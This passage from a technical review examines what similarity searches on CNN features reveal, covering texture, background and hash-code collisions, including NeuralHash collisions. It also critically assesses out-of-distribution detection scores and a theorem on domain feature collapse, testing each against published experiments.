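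A claim that A and B share a pattern that training taught the network to detect, and that few other database images share it as strongly, is more modest than the claim that the network treats them as the same thing. Researchers can test the modest claim in several ways:

- **Run control queries.** Search with other images of the same kind as A that have no counterpart in the database, and compare their best scores with A's. The average score of random pairs is too easy a standard, because the best of a million scores will be well above average.
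- **Count B's other appearances.** If 10,000 unrelated queries each return ten results from a database of a million images, an image should appear in 0.1 of the lists on average. An image that appears in 200 is a hub.
- **Add decoys.** For the zebra match, these could be striped wallpaper and a horse. If the wallpaper ranks above the zebra and the horse far below it, the match is about stripes.
- **Alter the query.** Turn it grey, blur its stripes or rearrange its parts, and record which change makes B fall in the ranking.
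- **Change the network.** Repeat the search with other layers, with a separately trained copy and with several random initializations of the same architecture. A match that appears only in the trained copies is probably due to learning.
- **Examine the predictions.** To claim that the network classifies A and B alike, compare its class scores for both images directly.

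## Unexpected matches that searches have found

Searches on CNN features have matched a cow to horses, a bird to open sea and a nail to a ski. Such matches have four main causes: the images share a texture, they share a background, the features lack a distinction that people make, or a program compresses the features into a code so short that different images get the same one. In several of the best-documented cases both images were ordinary photographs, so a strange match doesn't by itself show that the query was unfamiliar to the network.

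### Searching with part of an image

A match between two whole images doesn't show which part of the picture produced it. *Interactive Visual Feature Search* (Ulrich and Fong, 2022) presents a tool, Visual Feature Search, that narrows this down by matching regions. The user highlights a region of any shape in a query image, and the tool returns the regions of other images with the most similar features.

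The tool compares feature maps before pooling. In ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, these maps form a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 numbers at each. The tool shrinks the highlighted region to a mask on the same grid, with a weight $m_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 at each position, and slides the mask over the feature maps of every database image. If $f_{ij}$ is the list of numbers at one position of the query and $g_{ij}$ the list for the database image, the score for a shift of $a$ rows and $b$ columns is

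$$s(a,b) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} m_{ij}^2\; f_{ij}\cdot g_{i+a,\,j+b}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} m_{ij}^2\,\|f_{ij}\|^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} m_{ij}^2\,\|g_{i+a,\,j+b}\|^2}}$$

The tool scores each match by the cosine similarity between the two masked regions. A region two positions high and three wide contains 12,288 numbers and fits into the grid in 30 places, so a search of 50,000 images makes 1.5 million comparisons. The tool computes the database features in advance and uses a convolution to slide the region across each grid. In the 2024 version of the paper, Ulrich and Fong report that a search of that size takes an average of 0.26 seconds on one graphics processor.

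The region search takes layout into account, unlike a search on pooled features. Suppose one position in an image responds only to an eye and the position to its right only to a muzzle, and a second image shows the same face mirrored. Average pooling gives both images the same features, so their cosine similarity is 1. The region search can line up the eyes or the muzzles but not both, so its best score is 0.71.

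Highlighting a wheel doesn't fully separate it from its surroundings, because each position in a late layer depends on a large part of the image. Ulrich and Fong describe the tool as qualitative and recommend pairing it with quantitative analysis. Most of their findings come from one or two example queries.

### Shared texture

Ulrich and Fong used an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to search ImageNet's validation set with queries from ImageNet's test set, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch. The table shows whether the top results contained the highlighted kind of object.

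| Highlighted object | ImageNet query | ImageNet-A query | ImageNet-Sketch query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosque | Yes | No | No |
| Bell pepper | Yes | No | No |
| Unicycle wheel | Yes | No | Yes |

The similarity scores were also higher for the ImageNet queries than for the others. Ulrich and Fong attribute the two failed mosque searches to the unusual scale and texture of the queries. The 2024 version adds that the features of these mosque images seem closest to those of images with similar textures, whatever the images show.

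The ImageNet-A column is weak evidence, because the photographs in that dataset were chosen because ResNet-50 mislabeled them. The network computes its labels from the same late features that the search compares, so a search with a mislabeled mosque was likely to return something other than mosques. The sketches were not chosen for the network's errors, so the drawn mosque and the drawn pepper are better examples of features failing on an unfamiliar kind of image.

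The local-shape account can explain why the drawn unicycle wheel is an exception. Spokes and a rim are thin lines even in a photograph, so drawing alters them less than it alters the shiny surface of a pepper. Three sketches are too few to test this explanation, and the texture explanation also rests on people looking at a handful of results.

### Shared background

The bird matched to the sea comes from Bojanowski and Joulin (2017), in *Unsupervised Learning by Predicting Noise*, who trained an AlexNet on ImageNet without labels. They assigned each image a random point on a sphere as its target and trained the network to send every image to its target. Every few passes through the data, they let the images in each small batch exchange targets to reduce the total distance between features and targets. In symbols, they minimized

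$$\frac{1}{2n}\,\|f_\theta(X) - PC\|^2$$

over both the network's weights $\theta$ and the assignment $P$, where $f_\theta(X)$ contains the features of the $n$ images, scaled to length 1, and $C$ contains the random targets.

Bojanowski and Joulin looked up the nearest neighbours of several ImageNet photographs. The network did well on objects with a distinctive structure, such as trunks and fruits, but for a bird over the sea it returned images that resembled the sea or the sky. This match may rest on ripples, a horizon or a large smooth area. It can't rest on colour, because they had converted every image to greyscale gradients, which record only changes in brightness, to keep the network from grouping images by colour.

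The training used no labels, so nothing in it made the bird more important than the water around it. The features also contained less usable information about ImageNet's classes. A new classifier trained on them reached 36.0% accuracy, while an AlexNet trained with labels on greyscale gradients reached 57.4%. The query and the database both came from ImageNet, so this background match occurred within the training distribution.

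Animal and background are more clearly separated in wildlife camera photographs. Ulrich and Fong used the iWildCam dataset, which contains photographs from cameras at many sites. Their network had been trained on photographs from some of those sites to detect animals and name their species. When they highlighted an animal, regions in photographs from other sites scored about 0.9. When they highlighted a patch of background, only photographs from the same site scored above 0.7.

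With the same network and database, the highlighted region determined whether the search found similar animals or pictures from the same camera. High scores within a site are unsurprising, because a fixed camera keeps photographing the same trees. Low scores between sites don't necessarily mean the search failed, since a forest and a dry riverbed look different.

A search on pooled features could easily match the camera site instead of the animal. Suppose the animal in the query image fills 3 of the 49 positions, all positions have features of equal length, and the animal's features are orthogonal to those of any background. Suppose also that the backgrounds of two sites have a cosine similarity of 0.5. After average pooling, an empty frame from the same site scores 0.998 against the query, while a frame showing an identical animal at the other site scores 0.50, so someone searching for the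 animal would get a page of empty frames.

Ulrich and Fong also compared a VGG16 with an edited version of it. The original tended to label vehicles on snow as snowmobiles or snowplows, so another research group had edited its weights to make it treat snow like asphalt. When Ulrich and Fong highlighted the snowy ground under a vehicle, the original network returned snowy and icy scenes, while the edited one returned asphalt and several cars. For a scooter on snow, the original network's results included ice, floors and a tabletop, while four of the edited network's top five results contained cars.

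The paper presents this as evidence that the edit worked, and the change in the results supports that conclusion. But the original network's matches weren't mistakes, because the snow in the matched images does look alike. After the edit, the network's features no longer reflected a visible difference that had been making its labels less accurate. That would be a disadvantage for anyone searching for snowy roads.

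### Missing distinctions

In the iWildCam experiment, a search with a photo of a cow also returned horses. The best matches from the cow's own site scored 0.96, and the best matches from other sites, which showed horses, scored 0.94 and 0.93. For a deer photographed at night, the top three results were deer from three different sites, so moving to a new site doesn't always cause this error.

The network had also labeled the cow a horse, so the search shows what that error looks like in feature space more than it reveals a new one. The score is little help, because only 0.02 separates the same-site matches from the wrong animal. Some of that gap may come from the shared background around the cow.

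A linear probe on the features might still distinguish this cow from horses. A single cow also can't show whether the problem affects cattle in general.

A network's features in one region of an image can reflect a diagnosis that its features in another region do not. Ulrich and Fong searched chest X-rays using DenseNet-121, a CNN trained to recognize diseases in them. Their query was an X-ray of a patient whom the network had correctly diagnosed with an enlarged heart. When they highlighted the heart, the nearest regions were hearts of other patients with the condition, but when they highlighted a lung, the nearest regions came from patients with various diagnoses.

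The top five results for the two queries looked very similar, so the distribution of scores over the whole dataset is better evidence. When the heart was highlighted, patients with the condition tended to score higher than patients without it, but when the lung was highlighted, the two distributions were nearly identical. This comparison is more convincing than the others in the paper because it doesn't depend on a few top results, although the query was still a single X-ray.

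Features can also preserve a distinction that seemed unnecessary for training. Ulrich and Fong compared two ResNet-50s trained without labels, one on ImageNet and one on PASS, a collection of photographs without human faces or body parts. When they highlighted a person's face, the PASS network returned other faces, though generally with lower scores than the ImageNet network.

A second face query in the paper's supplement gave a weaker result. Several of the regions that the PASS network returned contained no face, although two came from images with a face elsewhere. Animal faces in the training photographs could explain the matches, as could simpler patterns such as a smooth oval with dark spots. Networks can also miss distinctions, even with much broader training. CLIP gives nearly the same features to some pairs of visibly different images.

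### Matching a star system to simulations

Astronomers have used ImageNet features on images that look nothing like photographs of objects. In *Simulated analogues II*, Al-Belmpeisi, Tuhtan and colleagues (2023) studied IRAS-2A, a pair of very young stars surrounded by gas and dust. Nobody can watch such a system evolve, so the researchers looked for moments in simulations that resemble it. Their catalogue shows three simulated pairs of stars at 100-year intervals from eight directions, with about 45,000 images for each type of observation.

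The researchers began with nine maps of IRAS-2A that show how fast its gas moves toward or away from the observer. They cropped and rotated the maps, filled in missing pixels, and ran them through VGG16 and VGG19. They then ranked the simulated maps by a combination of cosine and Euclidean distance. The 50 best matches for each map clustered in a few periods, mostly when the simulated stars were between 30,000 and 60,000 years old. These matches were similar but not identical to those astronomers had earlier picked by hand. That agreement is the best evidence in the paper that features learned from photographs can be used to find useful matches in such unfamiliar images.

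Researchers tried eight ImageNet networks with five distance measures on larger images of the glowing dust, and judged the eight top-ranked images from each combination by eye. DenseNet121 with Euclidean distance worked best. It found simulated images that resembled the observation at the centre and in the surrounding structures, such as the bridge of gas between the stars. Most other combinations returned matches that looked less useful. Because the researchers tested forty combinations on only one observation, part of DenseNet121's lead could be luck, and the paper gives no general reason to prefer it for astronomy.

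DenseNet121 also matched the spirals of gas around IRAS-2A to spirals that wind the other way. Al-Belmpeisi and colleagues regard this as a strength, because it shows that the features change little when an image is mirrored. This is useful for classifying ImageNet photos, since mirroring a photo of a dog doesn't change its label. It may do no harm here either, since the same spiral appears reversed from the opposite side, but it would be a problem for someone who needed the direction of rotation.

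Most networks' matches implied that the older, primary star was 25,000 to 60,000 years old, but ResNetRS200's matches came from much earlier moments and EfficientNetB7's from much later ones. The agreement among the other networks is only moderately reassuring, because their matches all came from the same small catalogue of three systems, which the researchers had chosen to match the general properties of IRAS-2A.

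Visual similarity wasn't what the researchers ultimately wanted, so they replaced the direct comparison of ImageNet features with a comparison trained on physical properties. They froze five of the ImageNet networks, not including DenseNet121, and added a small network that turns the features into 100 new numbers. Each training step used three simulated images. For each physical property $q$, such as a star's mass or the size of its disc, they measured the difference between the first image $a$ and another image $j$ as

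$$\frac{|q_a - q_j|}{q_a + q_j}$$

They added up these differences to decide which of the other two images was physically closer to the first. They then trained the small network to move that image closer to the first in feature space and the other farther away.

The five networks then gave similar results, but the range of plausible properties widened. The new matches suggested that the stars were less than 1,000 astronomical units apart, compared with about 2,300 before (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). The true separation is unknown, so this difference doesn't show which method is better. The training and test images showed the same simulated moments from different directions, so the test can't show how well the method would work on a new star system. Al-Belmpeisi and colleagues call the work a pilot study and warn against over-interpreting its estimates.

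### Coarse codes and NeuralHash

The fourth cause of strange matches arises after the network has computed its features. Apple's *Security Threat Model Review* (2021) describes NeuralHash as a program for telling whether two images are the same, even after resizing, cropping or a change of file format. Apple planned to use it to find known images of child sexual abuse in users' photo libraries, but withdrew the plan after criticism.

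NeuralHash's CNN turns an image into a list of real numbers. According to *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022), its training gives recoloured or rescaled copies of an image similar lists. NeuralHash then reduces the list to 96 bits by hyperplane hashing, as The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021) explains. Each bit records only which side of a particular flat boundary in feature space the image's features lie on. Two images collide when they have the same 96 bits.

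For a random boundary through zero, two vectors at an angle $\theta$ get the same bit with probability $1 - \theta/\pi$. With 96 independent random boundaries, the probability that they get the same code is

$$\left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}\right)^{96}$$

The chance that two images get the same code is about 3 in 10 million at a cosine similarity of 0.9 and about 1.2% at 0.99. The code therefore merges images only if their features are very close, but once they are merged, no threshold can separate them.

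In *ImageNet contains naturally occurring NeuralHash collisions* (2021), Brad Dwyer of the computer vision company Roboflow searched 1,431,168 ImageNet images for collisions, which are pairs of images with the same hash. He found 8,272 exact duplicates and 595 other collisions. Nearly all of the 595 were altered copies of the same picture, which NeuralHash is supposed to match. Only two pairs showed different things. One was a nail and a ski, and the other was a hatchet and a nematode, a kind of worm.

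The post gives the rate as 2 in 2 trillion pairs, which it gets by squaring the number of images. Squaring counts every pair twice and also pairs each image with itself. The number of distinct pairs is

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2} = \frac{1{,}431{,}168 \times 1{,}431{,}167}{2} \approx 1.02 \times 10^{12}$$

so the rate is 2 in about 1.0 trillion. If the codes of different images were independent and all $2^{96}$ codes equally likely, the expected number of collisions would be about $1.3 \times 10^{-17}$. Chance alone therefore can't explain even two.

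According to the post, all four images had solid-colour backgrounds. A plain background gives the network little to tell images apart by, and nails and skis are both long and thin. Such pairs probably had similar features before NeuralHash reduced them to bits, but the post doesn't compare the features, so it can't show how much the compression contributed to the matches.

The result is roughly compatible with Apple's test, in which 100 million photographs produced 3 false matches against a database of known abuse images. Apple doesn't give the size of the database. The two false-match rates per pair of images would be equal if the database held about 15,000 images, and Apple's would be lower if it held more. Apple also planned to require about 30 matches before anyone reviewed an account.

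Dwyer used a version of NeuralHash that a developer had extracted from Apple's software. Apple replied that its detection system would use a different version (MacRumors, *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version*, 2021). The collisions are still evidence about the extracted network, but not necessarily about the planned system.

### Collisions among faces

Collisions are much more common among photographs of faces. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (USENIX Security 2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel computed NeuralHash codes for 202,599 celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset and the same number of PASS photographs. They found 12 collisions between visibly different face images and none among the PASS images. The first face collision appeared after about $2^{16}$ (70,000) images, whereas an ideal 96-bit code would need about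 $2^{48}$ (280 trillion).

A pair of the face images was roughly 300 times as likely to collide as a pair of Dwyer's ImageNet images. No images in PASS collided, but a set of that size would produce only 0.04 collisions on average at ImageNet's rate, so this result doesn't show that PASS images are less likely to collide than ImageNet's.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel looked for the cause in the individual bits. Each bit should equal 1 for about half the images. For PASS, every bit did so between 35% and 65% of the time, but for the faces, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range. If bit $i$ equals 1 with probability $p_i$ and the bits are independent, two codes are identical with probability

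$$\prod_{i=1}^{96} \left( p_i^2 + (1-p_i)^2 \right)$$

A bit that equals 1 for 80% of the faces has the same value for two random faces 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a balanced bit. These imbalances lower the expected number of images before the first collision only from $2^{48}$ to $2^{43.5}$. The rest of the drop must come from bits that vary together. About 14% of the bit pairs agreed unusually often or rarely on faces, compared with 0.2% on PASS.

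The number of collisions is what an ideal code of only about 31 bits would produce. The other 65 bits may still be useful, because a few unusually similar pairs can produce most of the collisions. CelebA contains mostly frontal portraits with little variety in setting, and two such portraits may be far more alike than two faces in holiday photographs.

Blurring the whole photograph made collisions more common, with 12 under light blur, 126 under medium blur and 270 under strong blur. With only the face blurred, there were 6 collisions, which suggests that hair, clothing and background also help keep the codes distinct.

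Allowing inexact matches would make the code even coarser. In the tests reported in *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance*, accepting codes that differed in up to about a tenth of their bits wrongly flagged 1% of harmless images. Exact matching, however, missed about two thirds of the pairs that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel considered duplicates or nearly identical. Those pairs include separate photographs of a person in almost the same pose, which NeuralHash was not designed to match, so the figure is too high as a measure of how often it misses copies.

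Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel claim to be the first to demonstrate exact collisions in NeuralHash between unaltered images, and their conference abstract claims the first exact collisions of any kind. Dwyer had already published the nail and the hatchet in 2021, in a post the paper doesn't cite, so the claim to be first is wrong. The paper adds the measurement on faces, the comparison with photographs without people and the analysis of the bits. It also reports that Apple reproduced all of its results, and that a newer version of NeuralHash, which Apple began distributing around the end of 2023, has similar problems.

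Apple has not published what images it used to train NeuralHash, so the evidence doesn't show that faces are out of domain for it. The training set may well have contained many faces. The Eclectic Light Company wrote that the training pairs included images of child abuse, but Apple denies this in its document.

The same paper also found that PhotoDNA, a Microsoft program that uses traditional image processing and no neural network, gives similar codes to some different faces. In CelebA, one pair matched under a strict threshold and 32 pairs matched under a looser one. PhotoDNA has no training data for the faces to differ from, so a short image code can fail to distinguish very similar portraits even when no CNN produced it.

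## Detecting unfamiliar images from the features

A similarity search returns the closest image in its database even when nothing there is close, and a classifier assigns one of its labels to any image. People who use a CNN on uncontrolled images therefore often add a detector, a rule for rejecting images that the network shouldn't label. Most detectors leave the network unchanged and reduce its features or class scores to one number per image. They reject the image if that number is on the wrong side of a threshold.

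### Four common scores

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the top label:

$$s_{\text{softmax}}(x) = \max_k p_k$$

The detector rejects images whose value falls below a threshold. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reports that such a threshold helps somewhat with unknown objects but doesn't solve the problem of fooling images.

The energy score uses the class scores $z_k$ before softmax:

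$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Familiar images tend to have low energy. The energy $E(x)$ is related to the top softmax probability $\max_k p_k$ by $\ln \max_k p_k = \max_k z_k + E(x)$, where $z_k$ is the score for class $k$. The energy depends on the overall level of the class scores, which softmax discards. Class scores of (8, 0, 0) and (2, −6, −6) both give a top probability of 0.9993, but the energies are −8.0 and −2.0.

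The other two scores use the feature vector $f$ directly. For the Mahalanobis distance, one computes the mean $\mu_k$ of the training features of each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features vary within the classes. The score is the squared distance to the closest class:

$$M(x) = \min_k\, (f - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f - \mu_k)$$

The inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales each departure relative to the usual variation in that direction, so even a small departure gets a large weight if the training images vary little in that direction.

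The k-nearest-neighbour (KNN) distance makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It is the distance to the $K$-th closest training image,

$$D_K(x) = \| f - f_{(K)} \|$$

where $f_{(K)}$ is that image's feature vector, usually after scaling all vectors to length 1.

The two-feature classifier from the discussion of signal strength shows how the scores can disagree. It gives weight to the first feature, $u$, but none to the second, $v$. Suppose the familiar images of its two classes cluster around (2, 0) and (−2, 0), with standard deviations of 0.5 in $u$ and 0.1 in $v$.

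| Image | Features $(u, v)$ | Top probability | Energy | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical familiar image | (2, 0) | 0.999997 | −5.64 | 0 |
| Usual feature nearly missing | (0.1, 0) | 0.81 | −0.15 | 14.4 |
| Unusual feature added | (2, 1) | 0.999997 | −5.64 | 100 |

Familiar images have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of 2, so all three scores flag the second image. Of the three, only the Mahalanobis distance flags the third image, because $v$ has no effect on the class scores. The KNN distance would flag it too, since almost all training images have a $v$ between −0.3 and 0.3.

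### Measuring a detector

To compare detectors, researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar test images pass. The percentage of unfamiliar images that also pass is the FPR@95, and lower is better. If 389 of 1,000 unfamiliar X-rays pass, the FPR@95 is 38.9%. A detector that assigned scores at random would pass 95% of both kinds of image, so an FPR@95 of 80% is only slightly better than chance. Another common measure, the AUROC, is the probability that the detector scores a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation.

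Neither number depends on how often unfamiliar images turn up. Suppose 100 of 10,000 incoming images are unfamiliar and the FPR@95 is 16.2%. The detector rejects about 84 of the 100, but it also rejects 495 of the 9,900 familiar images, so about 85% of its rejections are mistakes.

An FPR@95 also applies only to the kinds of unfamiliar image in the test. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar data matter. This is because, for any given detector, an unfamiliar source could produce only images that the detector accepts. Whether a real source comes close to this has to be tested, and benchmarks test only the sources they include.

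### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argue that detectors based on class scores flag an image because it lacks familiar features, not because it contains new ones. An image of an unknown class strongly activates fewer of the network's units, which lowers the class scores and, in some networks, the feature norm. The second image in the table above is such a case. The hypothesis covers scores such as softmax and energy, but not methods that look for outliers among the feature vectors, such as the Mahalanobis distance.

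The hypothesis predicts that a detector can miss an unfamiliar object when a familiar one is also in the image. Suppose a dog classifier receives a photograph of a golden retriever beside a machine that appears in none of its training images. The dog activates the usual units, the classifier gives the top label a high probability, and the detector accepts the image as familiar. That decision is right if the task is to name the dog, but wrong if the task is to notice unknown machinery.

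A detector can also make the opposite error and treat an ordinary object as novel. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) points out that this can happen when an obstacle hides the object's familiar features. A dog behind a fence might therefore score as less familiar than a fully visible animal that isn't among the network's classes.

A third failure, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap", occurs when new classes closely resemble the training classes. A terrier breed that isn't in ImageNet has much the same coat, ears and muzzle as the breeds that are, so hardly any familiar feature is missing. The researchers used a tree of categories to choose new classes one to seven steps from the training classes. They argue that one can't say which score is best without controlling for this distance.

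Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, think the familiarity hypothesis leaves out useful information. Their attenuation hypothesis is that training gives small weights to some features because they don't help separate the known classes, although they could help separate known classes from unknown ones. The third image in the table is an extreme example. Multiplying its features (2, 1) by the weights of class one, (3, 0), gives (6, 0), which removes the unusual feature. Their method uses the features both before and after this multiplication. Results got worse when they removed either part, and they report that the full method significantly outperforms earlier ones across several architectures.

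This helps only if the network has a feature that responds to the new pattern. If nothing in training required such a feature, the machine beside the retriever may not change the feature vector in any distinctive way, and then no score computed from the features can detect it. How much a network misses for this reason should depend on how narrow its training was.

### The theorem on domain feature collapse

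*Domain Feature Collapse* makes this argument for networks trained on a single kind of image. The central quantity is the mutual information $I(a;b)$, which measures in bits how much knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. It is 0 if $a$ and $b$ are independent.

Yang and colleagues write $x_y$ for the class features of an image $x$, $x_d$ for its domain features and $y$ for its label. They then assume that training finds a representation $z$ that minimizes

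$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y)$$

The first term penalizes keeping information about the image, and the second rewards keeping information about the label. The representation must also be sufficient, which means that it preserves everything in the image that predicts the label. The theorem states that if all the training images come from one domain, the best sufficient representation has

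$$I(x_d; z) = 0$$

The proof has three main steps:

1. The image determines $z$, so $I(x;z)$ equals the entropy $H(z)$, the total amount of information in the representation.
2. Every sufficient representation contains the same amount of information about the label, so the second term of the loss is the same for all of them. The best one is therefore the one with the smallest entropy.
3. A representation based only on $x_d$ contains nothing about the label and isn't sufficient. One based on both $x_d$ and $x_y$ has to hold the label information plus something unrelated to it, which raises the entropy. That leaves representations based only on $x_y$.

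The paper's example is Barney, a purple cartoon dinosaur. A network that has learned to recognize dinosaurs by their shape might label him a dinosaur because colour never mattered in training.

### What the theorem leaves open

The proof requires the domain features to be independent of the class features, which is part of how Yang and colleagues define domain features. In real images, the same feature can indicate both domain and class. The pink and purple of stained tissue help to identify a disease, and they also distinguish the slide from a grey X-ray. A network that keeps colour for the diagnosis therefore also keeps some evidence about the domain.

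The assumption of ideal compression is even more demanding. Since the class features determine the label, the smallest sufficient representation contains only the label, which is 2.6 bits for six equally common classes. A network with this representation would discard the domain and every difference between images of the same class. Real networks do compress their features in this direction, as the tunnel experiments showed, but only partly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that full compression may not occur in practice.

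The theorem also doesn't fully explain the failure. A network could produce the label and have one extra unit, which is 1 for colon tissue and 0 for anything else. This unit is always 1 on the training images, and a constant contains no information, so the unit doesn't raise the loss and $I(x_d; z)$ is still 0 there. The representation meets every condition of the theorem, yet it would identify every X-ray as foreign. The theorem is about information within the training domain, whereas detection depends on what the network does outside it. The theorem therefore implies that training gives the network no reason to recognize its own domain, but not that the network can't.

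### Tests on eleven datasets

To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues assembled 11 datasets that each cover a narrow subject: butterflies, playing cards, colon tissue, satellite images (EuroSAT), clothing, food, garbage, plant diseases, rocks, kidney tissue and yoga poses. The datasets range from about 2,000 images (rocks) to more than 200,000 (kidney tissue). For each one, they trained networks on two thirds of the classes and kept the other third as unseen classes, repeating this five times with different splits. The out-of-domain images came from eight other collections, including handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes and chest X-rays.

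The next table gives the average FPR@95 for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the narrow dataset. The average leaves out the rocks, as the paper's summary does. ReAct caps unusually large activations before computing a score, and NCI uses the geometry of the class means. The last row uses DINOv2 without training on the narrow dataset.

| Score | Unseen classes | Out-of-domain images |
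|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| Energy | 65.3 | 41.4 |
| ReAct | 71.9 | 47.7 |
| NCI | 74.5 | 36.1 |
| KNN | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 59.9 | 16.2 |
| Pretrained DINOv2, KNN | 79.7 | 0.9 |

These results are among the most recent for narrow training sets, and the newest methods don't rank highest. NCI, from 2025, does worse on unseen classes than softmax, the oldest score in the table. Among the scores that use the fine-tuned network, the Mahalanobis distance, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018 for detecting unfamiliar images, has the lowest FPR@95 in both columns. Every score rejects less than half of the unseen-class images on average.

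For every score, out-of-domain images are easier to detect on average than images from unseen classes. The difference is surprisingly small, given how easily a person can tell a handwritten digit from a butterfly. On some datasets the order reverses. With the softmax score on EuroSAT, for example, 49.8% of out-of-domain images pass as familiar, compared with 41.3% of unseen-class images.

### How much domain information remains

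The difference between 38.9% and 16.2% in the table is evidence against the strict claim that training removes all information about the domain. Both results come from the same fine-tuned network and the same images, and no score could use information that the network had lost. The original Mahalanobis method also used earlier layers, which might explain some of its advantage, but the KNN score also does much better than softmax. A good part of the failure therefore comes from the softmax score rather than the features.

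Yang and colleagues connect detection results to information through Fano's inequality. For the question of whether an image is in the domain, with equal numbers of both kinds, it becomes

$$I(x_d; z) \ge 1 - H_b(e)$$

where $e$ is the detector's error rate and $H_b(e) = -e \log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$. Treating the averages above as a single test, softmax accepts 38.9% of out-of-domain images and rejects 5% of familiar ones, for an error rate of 22%. The features must then contain at least 0.24 bits about the domain, out of a possible 1. The Mahalanobis distance has an error rate of 10.6%, which raises the minimum to 0.51 bits.

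The features were the same in both calculations, so the lower figure doesn't measure how much information they contain. Good detection proves that the features contain information that distinguishes unfamiliar images, but, as Yang and colleagues concede, a network could hold much of this information even when detection is poor. They also concede that they don't measure the information directly.

One result contradicts the claim that the loss is inevitable. When the researchers fine-tuned DINOv2 on colon tissue, only 0.3% of out-of-domain images passed the Mahalanobis detector and 1.6% passed the KNN detector. The network had trained with labels on a single domain, as the theorem requires, yet its features still distinguished that domain from others almost perfectly.

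Averaged over the ten datasets, though, fine-tuning made DINOv2 worse at rejecting out-of-domain images. With the KNN score, it accepted 0.9% of them before fine-tuning and 25.4% afterward, while its FPR@95 on unseen classes improved from 79.7% to 61.9%. This is the most convincing evidence in the paper, because only the training changes while the architecture and score stay the same. It supports the moderate claim that narrow training makes domain information harder to use. The paper doesn't make this comparison for ResNet-50.

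### The colon network

The abstract illustrates the failure with an FPR@95 of 53% on MNIST digits for networks trained on medical images. But in the paper's tables, 53.0% is the average over all eight out-of-domain collections for the ResNet-50 trained on colon tissue, using the softmax score. On MNIST alone, its FPR@95 is 38.2%, which is still poor. The rate also varies widely between collections.

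| Out-of-domain images | Softmax | ReAct | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 3.3 | 41.0 | 16.7 |
| Places365 scenes | 36.9 | 52.4 | 6.1 |
| MNIST digits | 38.2 | 45.7 | 27.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.8 | 62.6 | 8.7 |
| SVHN house numbers | 63.5 | 77.2 | 15.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.9 | 64.2 | 9.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 72.4 | 72.3 | 3.1 |
| Textures | 96.1 | 74.2 | 13.2 |

The softmax score was slightly worse than chance at detecting textures as unfamiliar. The familiarity hypothesis may explain this. Tissue slides have little global shape, so a network that classifies them probably relies on fine patterns, and photographs of textures are full of those. Digits on a black background lack such patterns, and the softmax score detects more of the digits.

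ReAct accepts 41.0% of the chest X-rays, which the paper cites as evidence that the problem also affects neighbouring domains. But plain softmax accepts only 3.3% and energy 3.1%, so the features evidently do separate X-rays from colon tissue, and ReAct fails to use the difference. The Mahalanobis distance also does worse than softmax on these images, so its average lead doesn't hold for every kind of image.

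### Linear separation in ImageNet features

Dragan's (2020) master's thesis, *Demonstrating That Dataset Domains Are Largely Linearly Separable in the Feature Space*, provides evidence that a CNN can retain domain information. Dragan tested whether a flat boundary in the feature space of two ImageNet-trained CNNs, Inception V4 and ResNet V2 152, could separate ImageNet photographs from other images. He used four collections that differ from ImageNet to varying degrees: grey depth-sensor images of hands, anime drawings, famous artworks, and SUN, a set of photographs of scenes.

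For each collection, Dragan trained a linear support vector machine on 4,000 ImageNet training images and 4,000 images from the collection. This classifier looks for the flat boundary that separates the two groups with the widest margin. He tested it on 1,000 new images from each group, taking the ImageNet ones from the validation set because the CNN had not trained on it. The table gives the average accuracy over 30 repetitions, where guessing would give 50%.

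| Compared with ImageNet | Inception | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Depth images of hands | 99.93% | 100.00% |
| Anime drawings | 99.00% | 99.49% |
| Artworks | 97.43% | 97.63% |
| SUN scenes | 90.33% | 90.79% |

With more than 1,500 features, a boundary might separate almost any two groups, so Dragan also tried to separate two random halves of the ImageNet validation set, which failed as expected. The four other collections were also separable from one another, with accuracies between 97.4% and 100%, although some kinds of image, such as rangoli, scatter widely in the features.

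Dragan concludes that a network knows which domain it was trained for. This goes further than the experiment, because the support vector machine, not the network, drew the boundary, using thousands of labeled examples from both sides. A detector normally has no examples of the images it must reject. Dragan makes this point too, noting that there are endless kinds of out-of-domain image and that a boundary fitted to one kind probably wouldn't catch the others. The accuracies in the thesis therefore aren't comparable with the FPR@95 figures above, which come from detectors trained only on familiar images.

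The boundary may also depend on something other than the domain. ImageNet and SUN are both collections of photographs and share a few classes, such as valleys. Dragan suspects that some of their separation comes from biases in how people collected them. For example, many SUN images seem to be much larger than ImageNet's. The drawings differ from ImageNet in both subject and style, so a comparison with sketches of ImageNet's own classes would show more clearly whether the features encode the medium.

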